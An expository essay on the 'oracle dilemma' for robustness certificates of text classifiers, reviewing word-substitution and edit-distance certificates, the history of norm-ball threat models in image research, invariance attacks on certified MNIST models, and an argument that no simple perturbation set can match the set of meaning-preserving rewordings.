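# The oracle dilemma for robustness guarantees on text

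## What a robustness certificate for text promises

The oracle dilemma is an argument about the limits of mathematical guarantees for programs that read text. Researchers can prove that such a program gives the same answer for every text in a stated collection. The argument concerns whether anyone can describe the right collection.

The simplest program of this kind is a text classifier, which takes a passage and returns one label from a fixed set. A sentiment classifier labels a film review "positive" or "negative", and a safety filter labels a request to a chatbot "harmful" or "harmless". In what follows, x is the input text and f(x) is the label that the classifier returns.

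A classifier that is accurate on ordinary text can still change its answer after an edit that no human reader would notice. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report a model that labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but as positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Trying edits one after another can uncover such failures, but finding none proves little. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that an attacker can make millions of variants of a text by altering its words, and that training on known attacks leaves many of them unseen.

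A certificate replaces the hunt with a proof. Let S(x) be the perturbation set, meaning the altered versions of x over which the guarantee should hold. A certificate for f at x is a proof of this statement:

for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x).

The set also fixes the threat model, which is what an attacker may do to the input. The attacker may submit any member of S(x) and nothing else.

The statement says that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every text positive satisfies it for any x and any S(x). Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the fraction of test texts that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

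### The proof and the set

The proofs themselves can be very good. In the setting of Jia and colleagues, each word has a list of permitted substitutes and all the words may change at once, so a typical review in their film dataset has about 10^31 variants. Nobody can run a model on that many texts. Instead they use a technique called interval bound propagation:

1. The model represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers. For each position in the text, the method takes the embeddings of the original word and of all its substitutes, and finds the lowest and highest value of each number. These ranges form a box that contains every permitted choice.
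2. The method then works through the network layer by layer, computing the lowest and highest value that each unit could take given the ranges in the layers before it.
3. At the end it has a range for the final score. If the whole range lies on the positive side, then every one of the 10^31 variants gets the label "positive".

The boxes contain many points that belong to no listed word, so the method can fail to certify a robust model, but it cannot certify one that isn't robust. The best model that Jia and colleagues trained was certified robust with the right label on 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. Under an automated attack, it stayed correct on 75.0% of them, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Computing the certificates took five seconds, compared with over three hours for the attack.

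But the calculation takes S(x) as given. If someone added "bad" to the list of substitutes for "good", the arithmetic would still work. The box would grow, and if the final range still fell on one side, the method would issue an equally valid certificate. A proof can therefore be correct even when S(x) is a poor match for what anyone wanted to guarantee, and rechecking the proof will not reveal the mismatch.

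*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) makes this division unusually explicit. It uses Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by machine, to certify computations around a language model. One certificate bounds how far a query's embedding can move across a declared family of rewordings, and so whether a document search can change its verdict. Every certificate comes with a list of its assumptions, which Koomullil sorts into tiers. Some are axioms of logic, and some are standard mathematics or cryptography that a better library could eventually include. The last tier holds assumptions that "cannot be discharged by mathematics or cryptography", including ParaphraseOracle, the assumption that the declared rewordings preserve meaning. This is an empirical claim about language, so it needs regular review, unlike the premises of an ordinary theorem.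 The paper prescribes a new evaluation every quarter and whenever the paraphrasing model changes.

### Three usual kinds of set

Researchers mostly build S(x) in one of three ways. With a word-substitution list, S(x) contains every text that can be made by replacing words in x with their permitted substitutes. With an edit limit, it contains every text within a fixed number of edits of x. With an embedding region, which is similar to the norm balls used in image research, it contains every point close to the embedding of x, whether or not any real text maps to that point.

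Edit limits can count characters or words. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, count inserted, deleted and replaced characters, and obtain certificates for one and two such edits. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, count replaced words. Edit limits are still in use. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) takes its text certificate from earlier work on edit distance.

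The changes that certificates cover are few compared with the ways people rephrase things. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, tabulate sixteen earlier methods, of which twelve alter words or characters and four use balls around embeddings. None covers the rewording of whole sentences. This matters for one of their intended applications, a chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine when a user asks. Users may write "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?", and swapping in synonyms cannot turn one question into the other.

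### Defined by people, implemented as a list

Papers on certification tend to describe the set they want by appeal to human judgement, then prove theorems about a different set. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) first defines the set as a neighbourhood of x whose members share its label "from a human's perspective". In the next paragraph, for word substitutions, it uses the same symbol for all texts whose words come from "a pre-defined set consisting of semantically similar words". In the experiments, these words come from a table by Jia and colleagues, which the paper describes as built from the similarity of word embeddings, and no human judges the resulting texts.

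The substitution table comes from Jia and colleagues, who aim at edits that preserve the label. For each word, they take up to eight of its nearest neighbours within a distance cutoff, using an embedding space that other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart. At test time they also discard substitutions that make the sentence much less probable according to a language model. They write that they chose the lists so that an altered text "is likely to be grammatical and have the same label", but their theorem covers every text in the set, including any that are ungrammatical or have a different label. Zhao and colleagues state nearly the same aim and use the same table, but they omit the language-model filter and so certify a different set.

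With edit limits, the gap between what a method aims to guarantee and what its theorem guarantees can be larger. Wang and colleagues motivate their method with edits that preserve meaning, such as swapping synonyms. Their classifier labels many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. Meaning plays a part in how they choose and filter the copies, but the certificate covers any text that differs from the original in at most d words, with no condition on which words. With d = 1, a certificate for "The movie was good" also covers "The movie was bad".

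Embedding regions show the same pattern. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a small toxic-comment classifier against any change of up to δ in each coordinate of each word's embedding. Thapliyal writes that this "captures synonym substitutions, paraphrase variants", but adds that relating δ to actual edits requires a separate calibration. The definition also compares the original and altered texts position by position, so a paraphrase with one extra word falls outside the region however large δ is.

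A verifier needs a list, a count or a radius and can't take "a human would agree" as input, so substituting a formal criterion for human judgment is unavoidable, not careless. The useful question is how much this weakens the guarantee.

### Measuring the mismatch

The standard of comparison is an oracle, an idealised source that always gives the true label of a text, or the true verdict on whether two texts mean the same. No oracle exists, so researchers use judges, which are real people or models that can be wrong. Koomullil's ParaphraseOracle also uses judges, despite its name. GPT-5 wrote rewordings of 209 questions, and a panel of three other models voted on whether each rewording kept the meaning. The panel members agreed closely with one another, which suggests that they were consistent but does not show that they were right.

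Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) also stress, in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, that texts with the same label can differ in meaning. For example, adding "I saw it on Tuesday" to a review changes its meaning but not its sentiment. Two texts with the same meaning, however, must share any label that depends only on meaning.

Now let M(x) be the meaning-preserving set, all the rewordings of x that the oracle accepts as having the same meaning. Ideally S(x) would equal M(x). Two fractions describe how far it falls short:

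- The **missed share** is |M minus S| / |M|, the fraction of real rewordings that the perturbation set leaves out. It measures how far the set is too narrow.
- The **wrongly admitted share** is |S minus M| / |S|, the fraction of the perturbation set that does not preserve the meaning. It measures how far the set is too broad.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the text "The movie was good" has only ten candidate rewordings, not counting the original. A synonym list allows "film", "picture" and "flick" for "movie", and "kind" for "good", since a good person is often a kind one. Only one word may change at a time, so the list allows four rewordings.

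| Candidate | Same meaning, according to the oracle | In the synonym list's set |
|---|---|---|
| The film was good | yes | yes |
| The picture was good | yes | yes |
| The flick was good | yes | yes |
| It was a good movie | yes | no |
| The movie was a good one | yes | no |
| Good movie | yes | no |
| The movie was kind | no | yes |
| The movie was bad | no | no |
| The movie was not good | no | no |
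| The book was good | no | no |

Six candidates preserve the meaning, so |M| = 6. The list admits four, so |S| = 4, and three of those four preserve the meaning. The set is too narrow because the missed share is 3/6, or 50%, and too broad because the wrongly admitted share is 1/4, or 25%.

This set omits "It was a good movie", so a model certified over it could still label that sentence negative. Including a wrong edit can be worse than omitting a valid one. If the set also contained "The movie was bad", the certificate would prove that the model gives that sentence the same label as the original, and therefore that it mislabels one of them.

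Repairing the synonym list fixes only some of the errors. Deleting "kind" reduces the wrongly admitted share to zero but leaves the missed share at 50%. More synonyms cannot add "It was a good movie" to the set, because substitution keeps the number and order of the words. If "kind" stays on the list and several words may change at once, as in the sets of Jia and colleagues, "kind" combines with each of the good substitutions to add three wrong sentences, including "The film was kind". The set then has seven members, four of them wrong, so the wrongly admitted share rises from 25% to 57% with the same list.

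With only ten candidates and an oracle, anyone could drop the list and write down the six correct sentences. Real texts have too many rewordings to write down this way. The oracle dilemma is the argument that no simpler method can replace the oracle, because stating exactly which edits preserve meaning takes a judge as capable as the model being certified. Any set simple enough to verify will therefore leave out real rewordings, admit edits that change the meaning, or both.

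## How image research settled on the norm ball, and what went wrong

Researchers working on image classifiers had to choose a perturbation set several years before text researchers did. They settled on the norm ball, which contains every image within a fixed distance of the original, and built attacks, defences and certificates around it. Later experiments showed that some of those certificates covered images in which people saw something different from the original.

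To a computer, a greyscale image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A norm sums up a change to that list as a single size. Under the ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity") the size is the largest change to any one pixel. Under ℓ2 it is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under ℓ0 it is the number of pixels that changed at all. The norm ball of radius ε around an image x is then

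S(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}.

Take an image of four pixels, (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5), and two altered versions of it:

| Altered image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ0 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains only the first version, while an ℓ0 ball of radius 1 contains only the second. Colour images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a common ℓ∞ radius, 8/255, lets every value change by up to eight steps.

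### Why researchers adopted it

The norm ball gave researchers a quick way to label altered images. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could make a good classifier change its answer. Measuring how often this happens requires many altered images, each with a true label, and asking people to label them is slow. If the change is small enough, the altered image should show the same thing as the original, so the researcher can copy the original's label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this "label propagation". They trace the practice to a paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who meant the ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder problems.

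The norm ball is also easy to search. Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can compute whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the model's error. The standard attack moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, and repeats. The ball makes proofs easier too. Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues used for word substitutions, starts from a box of permitted values, and an ℓ∞ ball is already such a box.

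A shared norm ball also lets researchers compare defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard with evaluations of more than 120 models. Every entry faces the same attacks at the same radius, which is 8/255 under ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These radii come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label "should stay the same" throughout the ball. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds that without a precise threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

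### The missing attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues accepted that the ball was convenient but doubted that it had much to do with security. They found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small ball. In the real world, these rules most closely describe an attacker whose changes must go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that faces such an attacker and found no convincing example.

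The attackers that researchers found had more freedom than the norm ball allows. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will accept cropping or a recording of a television screen. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Papers on defences often mentioned a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it, but an attacker with that goal could knock the sign over instead.

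The norm ball models even unnoticeable changes poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change under all of these norms. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defended classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was robust within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. When they altered only background pixels more than two pixels from the pen strokes, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused an error, after a median of six tries. The missed share, as defined earlier, was therefore large. A larger radius would not have helped, because a ball large enough to include these images would also have included images of other digits.

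The usual reply is that robustness in a small ball is necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ball is "highly limited" and does not match real threats. But they argue that a model that fails inside it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, so the easier problem is worth solving first. Croce and colleagues use the same argument to defend their leaderboard. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also make it in *Position*, which looks back on a decade of such work, but they judge that the easier problem remains largely unsolved.

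This is a good defence against the charge that the ball is too narrow, but it assumes that every image in the ball has the same true label as the original. If one of them doesn't, a good classifier should change its answer there, so robustness over the whole ball is incompatible with good behaviour rather than necessary for it.

### Sensitivity, invariance and ε*

A classifier f can make two opposite kinds of error near a correctly labelled image x. O(x) denotes the oracle's label, and ⊥ is the label for an image that shows nothing from any class.

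- A **sensitivity example** is an altered image x′ that keeps the true label but changes the model's answer: O(x′) = O(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An **invariance example** is an altered image x′ that changes the true label but not the model's answer: O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥, but f(x′) = f(x).

Work on defences had concentrated on sensitivity examples. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, asked what those defences did to the other kind. Their central quantity is the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If y is the label of x, then

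ε*(x) = min{‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥}}.

A ball with a radius below ε*(x) contains no image of another class. Once the radius reaches ε*(x), the ball contains at least one, and any model that labels x correctly and gives the same label to everything in the ball must mislabel that image.

Suppose an image of a 3 lies 0.35 from the nearest image that people read as a 5, and 0.9 from a copy of itself shifted slightly to one side. A guarantee with a radius of 0.3 excludes the 5, but it also excludes the shifted 3, which the model may then misread. A radius of 0.9 includes both. No radius can include the shifted 3 and exclude the 5, because the norm ranks the two images in the wrong order. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues also prove that finding a distance that always ranks images correctly is as hard as the classification task. This lemma is important to the argument about text.

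### Changing the digit inside the ball

To find out whether this happens with real models, Tramèr and colleagues set out to change what people see in an image while staying inside the balls that researchers were using. They chose MNIST because no other image collection had models with strong robustness at sizeable radii, and many researchers considered it nearly solved. Their automated method worked like this:

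1. Start from a test image, say an 8, and gather the training images of other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images by moderate amounts, which should not change the digit, and pick a version close to the original 8.
3. For the ℓ0 attack, group the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and try copying different combinations of clusters into the 8. A generative model then estimates which result looks most like a real digit of the new class. The successful images differed from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average.
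4. For the ℓ∞ attack, move every pixel of the original towards the other image, but never by more than ε. They used radii of 0.3 and 0.4.

They made 100 images with each version of the attack. One author also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit on each pixel.

Forty human judges then labelled 100 digits each, half of them untouched. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the judges gave an image the same label and that label differed from the original.

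| Images | Share whose label people changed |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 0% |
| ℓ0 attack | 55% |
| ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.3 | 21% |
| ℓ∞ by hand, radius 0.3 | 26% |
| ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.4 | 37% |
| ℓ∞ by hand, radius 0.4 | 88% |

Careless judging cannot explain these figures, because all the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 untouched images and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

The 55% is uncertain because the paper's counts for the 100 images add up to 107. It reports that people changed the label of 55 images, kept it for 34 and reached no consensus on 18. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives 48, 34 and 18 in its text but 55% in its table. For the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, it gives 14 images in the text and 21% in the table. Perhaps the higher figures count every image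 for which a new label got the most votes, and the lower ones apply the 70% rule. Either way, people changed the label of roughly half of the ℓ0 images.

These percentages measure how often someone who searches the ball for a label-changing image finds one, not the share of images in the ball that are wrongly admitted. That share may be tiny, because a randomly chosen image in the ball usually looks like the original with added noise. Even a tiny share matters for a certificate, though, because a certificate covers every image in the ball.

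### A correct proof about the wrong set

The most telling test used a model that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019 with a certificate, a proof that for at least 87% of MNIST test images, the model would return the original, correct label for every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran the model on their own images at that radius. On the 100 images generated automatically, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with the judges on 12%, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

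People changed their label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so they kept the original label for 63% and 12%. The model's score is therefore what one would expect from a classifier that almost always gave the original label, as the certificate guaranteed. Nobody found an error in the proof. The mistake was to assume that people would see the same digit throughout a ball of radius 0.4.

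Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple case of a model that ignores changes this large and still does well on ordinary tests. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so shifting them by 0.4 rarely changes the thresholded image, and the classifier is very robust under ℓ∞. But the threshold also erases a grey stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, which a person can see. An image of a 1 and an image that people read as a 4 can therefore become identical after thresholding.

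Tramèr and colleagues give a more general explanation with a small mathematical model. The true label depends only on the sign of one feature, which equals +1/2 or −1/2. A second feature equals +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in a tidy dataset its sign almost always matches the label. A classifier that uses only the second feature scores nearly 100% on that dataset, even under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.99. Yet a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true label without changing the classifier's prediction. A test set from the same source will never reveal the problem. MNIST is tidy in this sense because its digits are centred and upright.

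Defended models without certificates were also affected. Among the ℓ∞ images at radius 0.4 that people now labeled differently, an ordinary undefended network assigned the new label 51% of the time, while the five defended models in the comparison did so between 8% and 27% of the time. The model with the 8% rate had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that radius. On the ℓ0 images, the rate was 80% for the undefended network and between 27% and 58% for the defended ones. This gap is less certain, because the earlier version of the work reported only 54% for its undefended network.

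Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people on the invariance examples, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on them than an undefended network. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training reduced the damage, but at large training radii those networks still did worse than an undefended one.

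### Equal distances in photographs

MNIST is an unusually simple dataset, but the same problem occurs with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues made two altered copies of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. One replaced the bird with a pineapple, and the other added nearly invisible random noise. Both changes had an ℓ2 size of 19. In a second pair, both changes had a size of 22, and one turned a hermit crab into a strawberry. Jacobsen and colleagues removed a tennis ball from a photograph, so that a strawberry became the subject. That change had a size of 23.2, smaller than a nearly invisible change to the same photograph, which had a size of 24.3.

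A classifier whose output stays the same under every change of size 19 will still label the pineapple a goldfinch, so a classifier that labels the pineapple correctly cannot be robust over the whole ball. The problem arises in any collection that contains small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels. It had not yet shown up in benchmark results for ImageNet, which Tramèr and colleagues attributed to weak defences, since nobody could train a network whose output stayed constant over a ball that large.

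One response is to replace the norm with a measure that treats directions differently. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses the data around each image to identify "unsafe" directions, and measures a change by how far it goes in them. Its main illustration shows four changes to one photograph, all with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours preserve the class, while the fourth change alters it. The new measure is designed to distinguish the fourth change from the others, which it can do because it uses information about the classes that a plain norm ignores.

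### Letting people rule on each image

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) dropped the norm ball altogether in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They proposed a contest around whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, a question that hardly anyone gets wrong. Attackers could submit any image at all, including a new photograph, a computer rendering or a collage. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) explain that earlier researchers could assume the label of an altered image because the changes were small. With no limit on the changes, a person had to look at the image to label it.

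A panel of people judged every submission. An attack counted only if the panel unanimously agreed that the image showed a bird, for example, while the model confidently answered "bicycle". One such image was enough to break a defence. The model could abstain on every attack image, but the rules required it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. Attackers had full access to the model's code and parameters.

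These rules remove both errors for clear images. An unusual photograph of a bird counts as a bird, however far it lies from any known picture, and an image that has turned into a bicycle counts as a bicycle. But the rules also make a certificate impossible, because a verifier cannot put bounds on a panel's verdict. The organisers therefore relied on weaker evidence than proof, offering half the prize money to the first defence to survive 90 days of attacks. Human judgement was also slow, so the proposal limited each team to ten attacks a day, and the judging worked only because the organisers threw out all the ambiguous pictures.

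The full contest may never have run. It was to start once someone had beaten three fixed attacks, two of which used norm balls, in a warm-up round. The contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% on all three, and includes a note that the organisers were "preparing to launch" the full version. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an index entry for the repository, dates that note to April 2020 and the last code change to September 2020, but neither source records a launch.

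### Why a small enough ball is safe

With images, one sound way to keep the ball is to make it very small. Brightness varies in fine steps, and nobody can see a change of one step in 255. If people cannot tell two images apart, they will give them the same label, at least when the original is clear. So ε*(x) is greater than zero for any clear image, and a ball with a radius smaller than ε*(x) has a wrongly admitted share of zero. Gilmer and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that sufficiently small changes are indistinguishable. A certificate over such a ball leaves out a great deal, but everything it covers is correctly included, so the necessary-condition defence holds.

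How small the radius should be is a practical question, and the standard 8/255 may already be slightly too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 model at that radius and showed people images that had fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels, which puts human accuracy near 90%, compared with 74% for the model. The human study was small, and the attack searched for the worst image in each ball. Still, a model that scored 100% on this benchmark would have to disagree with people on roughly a tenth of the attacked images. The remedy is to reduce the radius or check the images, and for photographs there are many radii below 8/255 to choose from.

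Unlike an image, written text can only be changed by whole characters or words, and replacing a single word, such as "good" with "bad", can reverse the meaning.

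## The argument, premise by premise

Since even a one-word edit can reverse the meaning of a text, anyone who wants a guarantee for text has to state exactly which edits it covers. The oracle dilemma rests on three premises about that choice:

- **P1.** A guarantee is worth having only if its perturbation set S(x) matches the meaning-preserving set M(x).
- **P2.** Deciding exactly which edits preserve meaning is at least as hard as the model's task.
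- **P3.** A set that a verifier can handle must have a description much simpler than the model.

Suppose some perturbation set met the condition in P3 and also equalled M(x) for every text x. Its simple description would then specify exactly which edits preserve meaning. By P2, anyone could turn that description into a solution to the model's task that is much simpler than the model. If the task has no solution that simple, no such set exists. For at least some texts, S(x) must then leave out edits that preserve meaning, include edits that change it, or both. By P1, the guarantee is then not worth having.

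The premises of this argument come from separate bodies of work. Critics of the norm ball supplied P1, and researchers who build verification software supplied P3. P2 appears in many informal remarks and in one proof about labels.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) come close to the conclusion for text in *The King is Naked*. They point out that a model certified around "the movie was good" may handle "the film was nice" and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". They also note that embeddings often place "good" and "bad" close together, so a set built from near neighbours can include sentences with a different label. Both observations are about the sets researchers were using. The dilemma is the stronger claim that every simple set must have at least one of these faults.

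### P1: the set should match what attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted attacker must make changes that nobody can detect. A content-preserving attacker may alter a given input in any way that keeps its content. Less restricted attackers may submit anything that looks genuine, anything that carries a required payload such as an advertisement, or anything at all.

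For text, M(x) describes the content-preserving attacker. Gilmer and colleagues consider this the tightest restriction on attackers that they could easily motivate with real security problems. Spammers have more freedom because they can write a message from scratch, so even a guarantee that covered exactly M(x) would be too narrow for a spam filter.

They conclude that without certainty about the attacker's limits, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security". A year earlier, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) made a similar point about proofs. They wrote that verification first requires a definition of all the inputs that the model should classify correctly. The region over which the answer should stay the same is presumably larger than the small neighbourhoods that researchers verified, with a "less readily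 specified shape".

Both works support a graded version of P1, in which a guarantee is worth more when its set more closely matches what attackers can do. Neither claims that an inexact set makes a guarantee worthless, so P1 is stronger than its sources.

### P2: informal versions

Researchers in formal verification have made remarks similar to P2 for about a decade. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) wrote in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that AI components are difficult to specify formally, and that doing so might even be impossible for tasks that resemble the Turing test. *VERIFAI* (2019) lists natural-language conversation among the tasks for which a formal specification is extremely difficult or impossible to write.

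*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives a reason, using the rule that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears. Stating the rule formally would require describing every possible stop sign in terms of pixels, and anyone who could do that could program the detector directly, without machine learning. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) likewise says that a proper specification of the inputs is "no easier than directly programming a solution". *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) makes the same point about telling dogs from cats.

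Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole system instead. For example, a specification can require a car to keep a minimum distance from other objects, whatever its vision component outputs. This works when the requirement concerns a physical quantity that a sensor can measure. It helps less when the system only labels text, because whether a label is right depends on what the text means.

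These remarks only partly support P2. They concern a full specification, which would give the right label for every input. A robustness guarantee needs less, because it starts from an input whose label is known and only has to state which altered versions are equivalent to it. Bollig gives robustness to small changes as an example of a property that people can formalise. P2 therefore needs a separate argument that comparing two inputs is as hard as labelling one.

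### A distance that always ranks inputs correctly

Tramèr and colleagues make that argument for labels. They start with a distance, which assigns a number to any pair of inputs. Researchers working on text often use rules instead, such as allowing only synonyms, but *Adversarial Gain* (2018) warns that these rules are hard to specify and may not preserve meaning.

Let O(x) be the oracle's label for x. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. In symbols, for any x, x₁ and x₂ with O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

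dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) applies this definition to text. In one example, a model must decide whether two questions are duplicates, and one of the questions is about the difference between analog and digital systems. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" keeps the true label, while replacing "difference" with "sameness" changes it. Each edit replaces one word, so a distance that counts replaced words is the same for both. An aligned distance would have to be smaller for "digitized" than for "sameness".

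Tramèr and colleagues prove in Lemma 4 that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, by showing how to construct each from the other.

1. **From a distance to a classifier.** Store one labelled example from each class. To label a new input x, compute its distance to every stored example and return the label of the nearest. One stored example has the same label as x, and alignment guarantees that it is closer than all the others. The answer is therefore always right.
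2. **From a classifier to a distance.** Let f be a perfect classifier. Define dist(x, x′) as 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and as 1 otherwise. Inputs with the same label are then at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, so the distance is aligned.

The published proof is longer and uses infinite sequences of inputs. It includes the claim that a strict gap separates the limits of two sequences of distances, which need not be true. The lemma still holds, because the classifier compares only one pair of distances at a time.

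Sentiment classification shows how much an aligned distance would have to encode. A classifier could store "A wonderful film" as its positive example and "A dreadful film" as its negative one. The review "I asked for my money back" shares no words with either, yet an aligned distance must place it nearer to "A dreadful film". Ordinary nearest-neighbour classifiers make up for a poor distance by storing many examples. Because this classifier needs only two, the distance must encode nearly all the information about sentiment.

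### A test for the same label

A perturbation set can be defined by any yes-or-no test that determines, for any two texts x and x′, whether x′ belongs to S(x). The test doesn't have to use a distance, and the lemma also applies to tests that don't.

An oracle that decides exactly whether two texts have the same label can classify text. If the task has C classes, we store one example from each of C − 1 classes and compare the new text with each in turn. If the oracle returns "yes", the new text has that example's label. If it returns "no" every time, the new text belongs to the remaining class. This takes at most C − 1 comparisons. Sorting news stories into ten topics takes at most nine, and classifying a review as positive or negative takes one, such as a comparison with "A wonderful film". If the oracle also rejects some texts as impossible to label, they form one more class.

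Conversely, a perfect classifier is enough to tell whether a text has the same label as x, since one can label both and compare. A set of exactly the texts with the same label as x would therefore amount to a perfect classifier.

### From the same label to the same meaning

M(x), by contrast, contains only texts that mean the same as x. Suppose the test decides whether two texts have the same meaning, and the stored example is again "A wonderful film". The test returns "no" for both "I asked for my money back" and "I loved every minute, especially the train chase", although the second is positive, because it contains more information. Storing more examples would help little, since almost every review includes something no stored review does.

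A test can draw finer distinctions than another and still be easier to run. Checking whether two texts are identical, character by character, draws finer distinctions than a test for meaning, and a computer can do it instantly. A test for meaning therefore need not be as hard as a test for labels just because it draws finer distinctions, so Lemma 4 does not prove P2 for meaning.

A short argument that does not appear in Tramèr and colleagues closes the gap. If a text x already implies a sentence p, appending p to x leaves the meaning unchanged; otherwise, it adds something new. An exact test for sameness of meaning, applied to x and the longer text, therefore shows whether x implies p.

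Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, give the definitions that make this precise. They define the meaning of a text, written ⟦x⟧, as the set of possible situations in which all its sentences are true. Appending p keeps only the situations in which p is also true:

⟦x p⟧ = ⟦x⟧ ∩ ⟦p⟧.

The right-hand side equals ⟦x⟧ exactly when p is true in every situation in ⟦x⟧, which is what it means for x to *entail* p. Merrill and colleagues use this fact for another purpose, to show that one can tell from an ideal language model's probabilities whether one sentence entails another.

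They illustrate the definition with the sentence "John has at least two cats". If John can have between zero and three cats, the sentence is true in two situations: he has two cats, or he has three. Appending "John has a cat" rules out neither situation, so the meaning stays the same, but appending "John has three cats" rules out the two-cat situation, so the meaning changes.

Now let x be a film review and p the sentence "The reviewer liked the film", where "the reviewer" is whoever wrote x. Appending p to "I loved every minute" adds nothing, so the test returns "yes" and the review is positive. Appending p to "I asked for my money back" changes the meaning, so the test returns "no". If every review is either positive or negative, this one question labels them all. If some reviews leave the matter open, a second question with the opposite sentence separates them:

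| Same meaning after adding "The reviewer liked the film" | Same meaning after adding "The reviewer did not like the film" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The review is positive |
| no | yes | The review is negative |
| no | no | The review leaves it open |
| yes | yes | The review contradicts itself |

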